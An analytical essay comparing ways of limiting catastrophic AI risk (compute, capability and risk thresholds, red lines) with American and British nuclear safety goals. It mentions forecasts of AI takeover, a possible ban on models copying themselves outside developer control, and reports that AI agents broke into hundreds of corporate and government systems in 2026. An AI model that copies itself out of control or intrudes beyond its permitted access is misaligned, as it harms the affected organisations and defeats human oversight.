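# Risk thresholds for AI: setting limits on catastrophic harm, compared with nuclear safety limits

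## What a limit on catastrophic risk is

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be before an activity must stop or change. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have used such limits, usually expressed as numbers, since the 1980s. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, have mostly based their limits on what a model can do. In either case, when a developer is about to train or release a model that might kill a great many people, through its own actions or by helping somebody do so, the practical question is how much risk is too much and who decides.

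In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, concedes that nobody can reduce the risks to exactly zero, but claims that the right choices can make them very small. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and doubts that good practice and moderate caution will bring the risks to an acceptable level. A developer could not use either "very small" or "acceptable" to decide when to stop.

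A company that goes ahead has therefore accepted some level of risk, whether or not anyone has written it down. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a company accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon with its system's help. As far as they could tell in 2024, no developer had a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept, and they think regulators are the most legitimate people to set one. That seems right, since most of the people who might die never agreed to the risk. That doesn't settle whether a regulator could tell when a developer had gone over the limit.

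### What a number has to name

Here, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. This matches ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and give the safety guide priority for frontier AI. It is hard to see how a limit on mass death could use the general definition, which would count the chance of curing a disease in the same quantity as the chance of starting an epidemic. Benefits can still be considered later, when somebody decides how much risk to accept.

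A limit on catastrophic risk needs a severity cut-off, and authors set it at different levels. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says his group counted an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The group borrowed these figures from some frontier AI laws. An attack that kills 60 people and one that kills 60 million both exceed that cut-off, so a single permitted likelihood for everything above it would be either very strict for the smaller attack or very lax for the larger one.

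Suppose a government limits the probability of some harm to 1 in 100,000 per year. If the harm is the death of any given person, which safety regulators call individual risk, the limit allows 80,000 deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. If the harm is a single event that kills at least 1,000 people, a societal risk, the limit allows one such event every 100,000 years on average.

If the government meant the event, it still has to specify the period and the source of risk that the limit covers. If the limit applies to each release, and the industry releases 100 models a year, each exactly at the limit, the chance of such an event is about 1 in 1,000 per year and about 1 in 100 over ten years. If the limit applies to the whole industry for a year, the chance over ten years is 1 in 10,000. The announcement is consistent with both readings, although the risk they allow differs by a factor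 of 100.

The American regulator of rocket launches raised its risk limit when it made the limit cover more hazards. Its rules used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. It replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million) for all three together, which, as Koessler and colleagues point out, is about the same total. The rule therefore stayed roughly as strict even though the number more than tripled.

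Public forecasts of AI catastrophe are rarely made with such care. Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 to serve on its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November, speaking as a private citizen on a podcast, he called the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports two more forecasts from a lecture he gave the week before the podcast. He said there was "maybe 20 percent" risk that within a year AI misalignment leaves an ordinary person dead, enslaved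 or caught in the collateral damage, and that the odds of a takeover are roughly even if developers build AI as fast as they can.

He gave estimates of 4, 10, 20 and 50 percent in under ten weeks, and much of the spread comes from differences in what he was estimating. The 20 percent covers a broader harm than takeover, and the 50 percent applies only if the industry is reckless. Only the rise from 4 to about 10 percent looks like a change of view about roughly the same event.

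Christiano adds that his September numbers are subjective beliefs and that he doesn't claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical article in Breakthrough Journal by two writers with long experience of disputes over nuclear power and climate change, calls for scrutiny of the actual pathways to catastrophe and of the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking figures. That is a fair request to make of any forecast, but it matters much more if the figure decides whether a company may release its product.

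### Compute, capability and risk

Because risk is hard to estimate, regulators and developers often limit compute or capabilities instead. Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability threshold is an ability at which the developer says extra safeguards are needed. A risk threshold is a likelihood and severity of harm, and a single model could cross all three kinds of threshold.

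Consider a developer that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, so the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. An American executive order, since revoked, had a similar trigger at 10²⁶. Before training starts, the developer can calculate the number of operations from the chips it will use and the length of the run, but nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do.

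Suppose that after a model is built, testers check whether it can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a biological weapon, and they find that it can. The model has crossed a capability threshold of the kind that several developers have written into their policies, and its developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model.

For the risk threshold, somebody has to estimate what would happen in the world after release. Let the limit be a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an attack that kills 1,000 people or more and that would not have happened without the model. Suppose, with figures invented for the arithmetic, that ten groups a year try to get the model's help with such an attack, that the safeguards fail against one group in 50, and that a group with the model's help succeeds one time in 1,000 where it would otherwise have failed. The yearly chance is then about

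10 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000, which is twenty times the limit. If better safeguards let through only one group in 1,000, the result falls to 1 in 100,000 and the release just meets the limit. The model's abilities are identical in the two cases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues along the same lines when he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds: the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do.

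The example also shows why measurement gets harder as a threshold gets closer to harm. Anyone with the developer's records can count operations. A capability test takes skilled testers, who may fail to draw out an ability that the model has, but they can at least test the model directly, which isn't possible with the ten groups. Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past incidents, and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. An error of a factor of ten in any one of the three terms makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

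The advantage of a risk threshold is that it directly concerns the harm people fear. A model trained with enormous compute may be harmless, and a dangerous capability may do no damage if nobody with bad intentions can access it. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. Until risk estimates improve, they think risk thresholds should chiefly help developers decide where to set capability thresholds.

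Some proposals use a measure that is easy to take and still related to danger. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested shared limits based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to The Geek's *OpenAI предложила ограничить мощность будущих нейросетей ради безопасности*, leading developers would agree not to pass these limits until they had more reliable tools for monitoring how models behave. Perplexity is far easier to measure than risk, although the companies would need a common way of measuring it, and it tracks ability more closely than compute does. But Pachocki said that OpenAI's models began to make marked progress in mathematics and cybersecurity at a certain quality of training, and that the developers had not known beforehand which abilities would appear. Developers would know where to stop under a perplexity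 limit, but they would not have an estimate of how likely disaster is on either side of it.

### When a limit is a red line

Calls for "red lines" on AI grew louder in the autumn of 2026. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for agreed international ones in September, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports, and an opinion piece in October, Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), took cybersecurity as the model for making them enforceable: define the lines, test them, prove compliance. The term needs a tighter meaning than it usually gets. A red line is a limit fixed in advance that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit and whatever competitors do. Four tests separate it from other limits:

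- The limit exists before anyone knows how the model in question has scored.
- It names a harm or a forbidden act.
- Someone other than the developer judges whether the developer has kept to it.
- It has no exceptions.

It matters when the limit is set, because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count protection against this motivated reasoning among the main arguments for risk thresholds. They also recognize that if the company cannot change the limit, it has a reason to lower its risk estimate instead. In the example above, the developer could keep its weaker safeguards and still meet the limit by deciding that a group succeeds one time in 20,000 instead of one in 1,000, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. A limit fixed in advance is therefore of little use unless someone outside the company judges the estimate.

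Anthropic's latest delay is a real restraint, but it falls short on this point because the company alone decides when it ends. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027 to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will wait longer if it finds the improvements insufficient in January. Amodei's essay also asks for legislation that would let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to society. The authorities would then judge the risk, although "unacceptable" would still need a definition.

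A red line is set on a harm or an act because people keep finding good reasons to move a limit on a stand-in for harm, such as training compute. If a new training method halves the compute that a dangerous ability requires, the old compute limit becomes too loose. If a very large model proves harmless, its developer will reasonably ask for the limit to be relaxed. Neither development is a reason to change a limit on the chance of a thousand deaths, or a ban on, for example, letting a model copy itself to computers outside its developer's control.

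The ban on exceptions is the most demanding of the tests, and Koessler and colleagues do not want risk thresholds to meet it yet, mainly because current risk estimates are too poor to be the sole basis for a decision. They would have a company weigh a threshold alongside other considerations, such as whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. A company might also leave a capability threshold in place despite a bad risk estimate, because the capability brings large benefits or because the estimate looks unreliable. This is a strong argument against an exceptionless limit on estimated risk, because a rigid rule at 1 in 100,000 would stop harmless models and allow dangerous ones whenever part of the estimate was badly wrong. The argument is much weaker against an exceptionless limit on conduct that an inspector can observe.

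A limit can thus be numerical without being strict. The EU's compute threshold is an exact number, but a developer that exceeds it may continue with extra duties. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements, not to shut down a plant that misses a figure. A strict limit also doesn't need a number. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. It contains no probability, but a single valve whose failure alone could kill somebody would breach it. Google's AI principles of 2018 were neither numerical nor strict. Where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, so Google made the judgment itself and a large enough benefit could justify any risk.

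### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia, according to Harvard Gazette, and OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models over safety concerns. By late November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were asking whether some unreleased models could be released safely at all, according to an Axios report cited in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

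Governments and companies responded with a declaration that contains no figure for how much risk is too much. On 9 November, nine heads of state and government and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and the developers among them promised mechanisms to shut their models down. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

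Amodei's essay followed on 30 November. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, one of his proposals would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objected that nobody can enforce such a block until the capability measures exist, and that Amodei himself concedes they are still in development. The objection is stronger against a limit on risk itself, because risk is harder to measure than capability.

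## The numbers nuclear regulators use

Desai's objection, that nobody can enforce a limit until the measures exist, was true of nuclear power for about twenty years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. Engineers had no method for estimating how likely a reactor accident was, so they assumed that certain severe accidents would happen, calculated the consequences pessimistically, and relied on several layers of protection. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in August 2025, regulators in those years did not directly address how safe was safe enough or quantify the risk they were accepting.

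### From Farmer's criterion to the trial goals of 1980

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging a reactor by the frequency and consequences of each possible accident, measuring consequences by the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released. On a graph of frequency against size of release, such a criterion is a downward-sloping line. It allows occasional small releases but requires large ones to be very rare. A design fails if any of its possible accidents lies above the line.

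If the horizontal axis shows deaths instead of iodine, the graph becomes an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A steeper limit line means the regulator is stricter about large accidents. Suppose the line allows accidents with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years. If it allows accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, the permitted frequency falls tenfold when deaths rise tenfold. If it allows them only once in a million years, the regulator is treating one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than ten accidents with 100 deaths each.

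In October 1975, the American Reactor Safety Study introduced a method for calculating the frequencies, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and multiply the probabilities of the steps in each sequence.

Meanwhile, American officials had been proposing limits, two of which used the same figure for quite different kinds of accident. In 1973 the regulator's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They counted an accident as serious if it exposed people to more radiation than the reactor siting rules allowed. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises the regulator, proposed the same frequency but, according to NRC, defined a serious accident as one with consequences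 like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. The second limit was much laxer because it didn't count smaller accidents.

After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the committee urged the NRC to adopt numerical goals, and in October 1980 it proposed a trial set of rules. Most of the rules set an upper limit, beyond which a plant was unacceptable, and a lower goal. They covered dangerous conditions inside the reactor, the risk to the people living closest, and the total risk to society. The goal for large-scale melting of the fuel, for example, was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Below the limits, operators would still have to make any improvement that was worth its cost.

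To set limits on the risk to society, the committee compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant was thought to kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large power station can generate in a year. The committee set its upper limit for nuclear power at 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, equal to the lowest estimate for coal, and its goal at fewer than two. The limits for early deaths, which follow soon after an accident, were five times lower.

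The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, through a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 for early deaths. This makes sense only as an exponent, because multiplying every early death by 1.2 would not penalise large accidents in particular. An accident with N early deaths then counts as N^1.2 deaths:

- 1 death counts as 1.
- 100 deaths count as about 250.
- 1,000 deaths count as about 4,000.

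The committee also applied the weighting to safety spending, proposing that an operator spend up to $5 million for each weighted early death averted. This appears to justify spending up to $5 billion to prevent a thousand separate accidents with one death each, and up to about $20 billion to prevent one accident with a thousand deaths.

The committee described choosing such rules as mainly a social and political task. For example, the reactor company General Atomic proposed two alternative limits on eventual cancer deaths from accidents with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year: 100 under a "balanced" policy, or 0.1 under a stricter one. The limits differ by a factor of a thousand, and the NRC could not have chosen between them by calculating accident risks.

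### The American goals of 1986

The NRC adopted two qualitative goals in August 1986. The first is that nuclear plants should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individual members of the public. The second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

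Nobody could test a plant against the word "significant", so the NRC added two quantitative health objectives (QHOs):

- For an average person living within 1 mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents that Americans are generally exposed to.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

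The NRC reasoned that people would have no special concern about living near a plant if it added so little to their risk. It did not claim that any addition above 0.1 percent would be significant.

To turn the percentages into yearly risks, one needs the background death rates. The figures in current use rest on about 5 accident deaths per 10,000 people a year and about 2 cancer deaths per 1,000. Multiplying by 0.001 gives

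0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million a year, for prompt death, and

0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000 a year, for cancer death.

The NRC reports these values from industry guidance for new types of reactor, which it endorsed with clarifications in 2020. In a town of 10,000 people near a plant, about 5 people would die in accidents and 20 of cancer each year even without the plant. A plant that just met both objectives would add, on average, one prompt death every 200 years and one cancer death every 50 years.

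Both objectives limit the average risk to people in a given area, so the size of the area affects how strict they are. A 1983 trial version of the cancer objective covered everyone within 50 miles of the plant. People far from the plant face little risk and lower the average, so narrowing the radius to 10 miles made the same 0.1 percent limit harder to meet.

The objectives don't depend on how many people live in the circle, however. At exactly the cancer objective, a plant with 1,000 people within 10 miles would cause an average of one cancer death every 500 years, while a plant with a million would cause two every year. The advisory committee noted in 1985 that the cancer objective limited individual risk, not societal risk. The second qualitative goal is about society, but neither QHO sets a numerical limit on the chance of an accident that kills many people.

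The QHOs also leave out damage other than death. NRC staff noted in 1997 that the Chernobyl accident had shown how much harm contaminated land can do to a society, yet the NRC has never adopted a goal for limiting land contamination. The QHOs therefore provide no model for a limit on very large economic losses from AI.

### Why engineers work with surrogates

To check a plant against the QHOs, an analyst has to estimate how often the fuel suffers severe damage, how often the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) then fails, and how much radioactive material escapes. The analyst then estimates where the wind carries the material, how many people leave in time, what doses the rest receive and how many of them die. Every step adds uncertainty, and the later steps depend more on the weather and the people living nearby than on the plant. An engineer deciding whether to install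 another pump needs a measure that the pump directly affects. The advisory committee said in 1996 that relying on the QHOs alone was impractical for routine decisions about individual plants.

The NRC therefore uses surrogates, which are limits on events inside the plant that come before any deaths. The table lists them with the goals they serve.

| Level | What it limits | Figure |
|---|---|---|
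| Qualitative goals | Added risk to individuals and to society | None |
| QHOs | Yearly risk of prompt death within 1 mile | 1 in 2 million |
| | Yearly risk of cancer death within 10 miles | 1 in 500,000 |
| Large release frequency | Accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
| Core damage frequency | Accidents that severely damage the fuel | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
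| Large early release frequency (from 1997) | Large releases before the people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |

Core damage is the simplest of these to estimate, because it depends on the reactor, its safety equipment and its operators. The figure applies to each reactor, so a fleet of 100 reactors that all just met it would have severe fuel damage about once a century. Core damage need not hurt anyone outside the plant, since the containment may hold, so the NRC also used a subsidiary objective that the containment should fail in no more than one core damage accident in ten. Multiplying the core damage figure by this one gives a release frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year.

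The large release figure was harder to use. The NRC proposed 1 in 1,000,000 in 1986 without defining "large", and its staff spent several years looking for a definition. They tried a release big enough to kill at least one person promptly off the site. In 1993, as NRC recounts, they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the QHOs. A small invented example shows why. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of the plant and a release kills one of them. If such a release happens once in a million years, the average person's yearly risk is

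0.000001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or 1 in a billion, which is 500 times lower than the prompt-death objective. The staff had meant to find a convenient substitute for the QHO and would have created a much tougher limit. The NRC agreed to end the search.

Large early release frequency took over much of the role. The industry's Electric Power Research Institute introduced the term in 1995, and NRC staff proposed a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year in 1997. The measure counts a significant release only if it comes before effective evacuation of the people close by, so that some of them could suffer prompt harm. Timing matters because people who have left cannot die promptly from the release. The staff chose the figure from existing risk assessments as the value needed to meet the prompt-death objective without undue strictness. One can check how the two fit together by dividing the objective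 by the guideline:

0.0000005 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.05.

Meeting the early release guideline thus keeps a plant within the QHO as long as an early release kills, on average, no more than 5 percent of the people within a mile. At a site where it would kill 20 percent, a plant could meet the guideline and still pose four times the risk the objective allows. Any surrogate is only as reliable as the assumed link between the event in the plant and the deaths outside.

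### The British bands and ALARP

British regulators start from three bands of risk instead of a single goal. The bands come from the Tolerability of Risk framework, which the Health and Safety Executive extended to other industries. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable, and a risk in between is tolerable. For workers, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 and the lower one is the same.

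Even when a risk is tolerable, an operator must reduce it further if it reasonably can. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the nuclear industry usually calls "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that an operator may refuse a safety measure only if it can show a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice in money, time or trouble and the risk the measure would remove.

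As an invented example, suppose a filter costs £3 million and would prevent 0.2 deaths on average over the rest of a plant's life, and the operator values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £400,000, so the filter would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. ONR has no formula for when disproportion becomes gross, but for high risks its starting point is a factor of 10, taken from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. With that factor, the operator would have to spend up to £4 million, so it would have to fit this filter but could refuse one that cost £10 million.

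An operator can use a cost-benefit analysis to support its safety case, but ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the guide its inspectors use to judge safety cases, tells them not to accept one as the whole argument or as a reason to fall short of established good practice. An operator could not, for example, justify leaving out a standard safety system by calculating that it costs more than its benefits are worth.

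ONR calls the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk the basic safety level (BSL). Inspectors mainly use the lower boundary to decide when to stop pressing for improvements. The legal duty to keep risk ALARP applies in every band, so an operator in the broadly acceptable band must still take any further measure that is reasonably practicable. Inspectors put most of their effort into the middle band and anything above it. The numbers are guidance for inspectors and have no legal status of their own.

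For accidents, ONR sets the BSL for an individual's yearly risk of death at 1 in 10,000 and the lower level at 1 in 1,000,000. The BSL marks what is barely tolerable for the person most at risk, while the American QHOs are goals for an average person in an area. The BSL is 200 times the QHO for prompt death, but because of this difference, the ratio is a poor measure of how permissive the British system is. The lower British level is a fairer comparison. The QHO for prompt death is half that level, and the other QHO is twice it.

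### The dose ladder

ONR is rewriting its principles, and its consultation on them closed on 18 September 2026. *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (ONR, 2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final version. Until that version is published, the 2014 edition, last revised in January 2020, still applies.

ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) includes a scale of permitted frequencies for accidents that expose a person off the site to radiation. It gives doses in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert, a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the harm different kinds of radiation do to different parts of the body. ONR assumes a 5 percent risk of death per sievert for the general population, so 1 mSv gives a person about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from the exposure, usually from cancer many years later. British law limits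 the dose to a member of the public from a site's normal operation to 1 mSv a year, and the dose to a radiation worker to 20 mSv a year.

The frequencies below come from the draft and match those in the 2014 edition. The last column gives the response that the 2014 edition associates with each dose.

| Dose to a person off the site | BSL (per year) | Lower level (per year) | What to expect outside the site |
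|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 mSv | 1 | 1 in 100 | Extra radiation surveys, possible advice about local food |
| 1–10 mSv | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Probable food restrictions, possible sheltering very close by |
| 10–100 mSv | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Food restrictions for many kilometres, probable sheltering or iodine tablets, possible evacuation next to the site |
| 100–1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Extensive food restrictions, probable evacuation of people nearby |
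| Over 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | A risk of prompt death, so analysts must also check the limit on large accidents |

Each frequency is the total for all accidents at one facility that could give a dose in that band. The 2014 edition adds that no single class of accident should contribute more than about a tenth of the total. The dose is what a hypothetical person would receive by staying directly downwind for the whole release, normally at the nearest occupied place or a kilometre away, whichever is closer.

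This is Farmer's idea with doses in place of iodine. Each step up multiplies the dose by ten and divides the permitted frequency by ten, so every band allows about the same risk. Take the top dose in each of the first four bands. In the lowest, a dose of 0.001 sieverts once a year, at a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, gives

1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 a year.

The next three bands give the same answer. In the highest band ONR assumes that the dose is always fatal, which adds 0.0001. The total is

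4 × 0.00005 + 0.0001 = 0.0003,

or 3 in 10,000 a year, for somebody who is always downwind. In reality the wind usually blows elsewhere. ONR calculates that the actual risk to a person just outside a facility that only just meets every BSL is about 1 or 2 in 100,000, comfortably below the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the whole site. The ladder and the limit on individual risk therefore agree, and an inspector can often use the ladder without working out anyone's chance of death.

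Yearly figures can hide a short period of high risk. If maintenance work raised the chance of a fatal accident to a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year for two weeks, those weeks would add about 4 in 100,000 to the year's total. The plant could still meet the BSL for the year, despite spending two weeks at ten times the permitted rate. ONR does not let operators justify such a period simply because it is short, or by averaging the risk over a longer time. The operator has to assess the period separately and have controls in place for it.

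The draft mostly changes the lower end of the scale. The 2014 edition calls the lower levels "basic safety objectives" and treats them as benchmarks of modern standards. The draft renames them "regulatory focus levels" and tells inspectors not to regard them as targets. It also renames the numerical targets "risk indicators" and merges the separate limits on individual accident risk on and off the site, which already had the same values. ONR (2026) proposes making some of the lower levels less strict. The level for a person's yearly dose off the site in normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, and three others would also rise by a factor of five or ten. More changes may follow, because ONR intends to update the framework once it has the findings of a government expert panel on tolerable nuclear risk.

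### The limit on accidents with many deaths

The ladder is based on the dose to one hypothetical person, so its limits are the same for an accident that affects a village as for one that affects a city. Suppose an accident gave 200,000 people a dose of 10 mSv each. At 5 percent per sievert, each person's added risk of death would be 1 in 2,000, and about 100 of them would eventually die from it. Somebody close to the plant might receive more than 1,000 mSv, which would put the accident in the highest band of the ladder. Even there, the BSL is 1 in 10,000 a year, and it would be the same if only a handful of people lived nearby.

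ONR therefore sets a separate limit on societal risk. For accidents at a site that cause 100 or more immediate or eventual deaths from radiation, the BSL is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower level is 1 in 10 million. The draft keeps both figures from the 2014 edition. The BSL figure goes back to the 1990 Barnes report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station, which found that an accident causing one hundred to several hundred deaths should not happen more than once in 100,000 years.

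An accident's death count depends on which deaths the rules include. ONR counts only deaths in the United Kingdom within the first 100 years, and it warns against adding up trivial doses across large populations to produce a death toll. An accident that would kill 80 people in the United Kingdom and 80 in France would not reach the 100-death limit, because only the first 80 count. ONR also intends the 100-death figure to represent other harms to society that are not counted directly, such as environmental damage and cleanup costs.

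ONR's limit is a single point on an F-N curve because, like the cut-off of 50 casualties that Casper's group used for AI, it does not distinguish between accidents above the threshold. If ONR extended it into a line on which the permitted frequency fell tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, accidents with 100,000 or more deaths could happen no more than once in 100 million years. With the exponent of 1.2 from the American trial goals, the limit would be about once in 400 million years. Neither regulator uses such a line for the largest accidents. That may matter little for a power station, where the amount of radioactive material limits the harm, but it would matter a great deal for a technology with no obvious upper bound on deaths.

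For its own purposes, ONR treats this societal limit as equivalent to the release frequencies that regulators elsewhere use. On that basis, the American large release figure of 1 in 1,000,000 is ten times stricter than the British BSL, and the early release guideline equals it. The match is loose, however, because the American staff had in mind releases that might kill a single person near the fence within weeks, while the British limit starts at 100 deaths, most of them from cancer, years later and far from the site.

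Neither country's numbers cover deliberate attacks. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. ONR judges security qualitatively, on the grounds that intelligent adversaries plan their actions, which makes the risk less suited to numerical estimates than many safety problems are. In the example of the AI model and the ten groups seeking a weapon, all the risk came from such adversaries, so neither regulator would have put a number on it.

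## How far the nuclear numbers bind and how reliable they are

Neither the American nuclear regulator (NRC) nor the British one (ONR) requires operators to prove that the risk of disaster is below one in a million before running a reactor, although people who want strict limits on AI often claim this. The NRC uses 1 in 1,000,000 as a guideline for large releases, and ONR uses it as the level of individual risk below which its inspectors stop pressing for improvements. The NRC and its predecessor licensed many reactors before probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) arrived in 1975, so the owners could not have proved any such figure.

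### What binds an American plant

The binding American standard is "adequate protection", which Congress wrote into law in 1954. The NRC decides plant by plant whether a reactor and its site provide it, and presumes that a plant that complies with the regulations does. In a 1995 policy statement in the Federal Register, the NRC explained that it had generally regulated by deterministic rules. These rules take a set of challenges to safety and specify how a plant must cope with them, without requiring a calculation of the overall risk.

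One rule of this kind is in Part 53, the NRC's new regulations for advanced reactors. It sets a dose limit of 25 rem (250 mSv) over two hours for accidents that engineers must design a plant to withstand, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Engineers assume that the accident happens, calculate the dose close to the plant, and change the design if the dose is too high. An accident that meets the limit can still cause harm. At ONR's figure of 5 percent per sievert, a person who received the full 250 mSv would have about a 1 in 80 chance of dying from it.

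A plant can break a rule and still provide adequate protection. The NRC grants exemptions when other measures protect the public equally well. It can also require more of a plant that follows every rule if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard.

When the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, it said they did not replace its regulations and could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. In 1990 the commissioners who head the agency went further and ruled out using the goals for specific licensing decisions. Writing to the staff on their behalf, Chilk (1990) said in *Implementation of the Safety Goals* that PRA techniques had improved, but their results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards or requirements. The plants whose assessments the NRC had sampled appeared to do better than the QHOs required, so the commissioners don't seem to have been protecting plants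 that would have failed to meet them.

The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge its own rules. Suppose it is considering whether to make existing plants install another source of backup power. If the plants need it for adequate protection, the NRC must require it whatever it costs. Otherwise, a regulation called the Backfit Rule allows the NRC to require the equipment only if it would substantially increase safety and the improvement would justify the cost. NRC staff regard a cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as clearly substantial. Reducing the frequency from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 would therefore clearly be substantial, but reducing it from 1 in 100,000 to zero might not be.

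In 1998 the advisory committee asked the NRC to consider adding an upper limit, above which it would act immediately. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, advised the commissioners against it on behalf of the staff. He argued that the rules already had a similar structure, with adequate protection at the top, and that the NRC needed more experience before defining adequate protection in numbers. He described the goals as "not limits, but something to strive to attain". Vietti-Cook (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, informed him that the commissioners had turned down a staff proposal to make the prevention of severe core damage a separate qualitative goal.

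Adequate protection has two features of a red line. The NRC judges whether a plant provides it, and cost does not excuse a plant that falls short. But the NRC makes this judgment case by case, with no figure fixed in advance that an outsider could use to identify which plants would fail.

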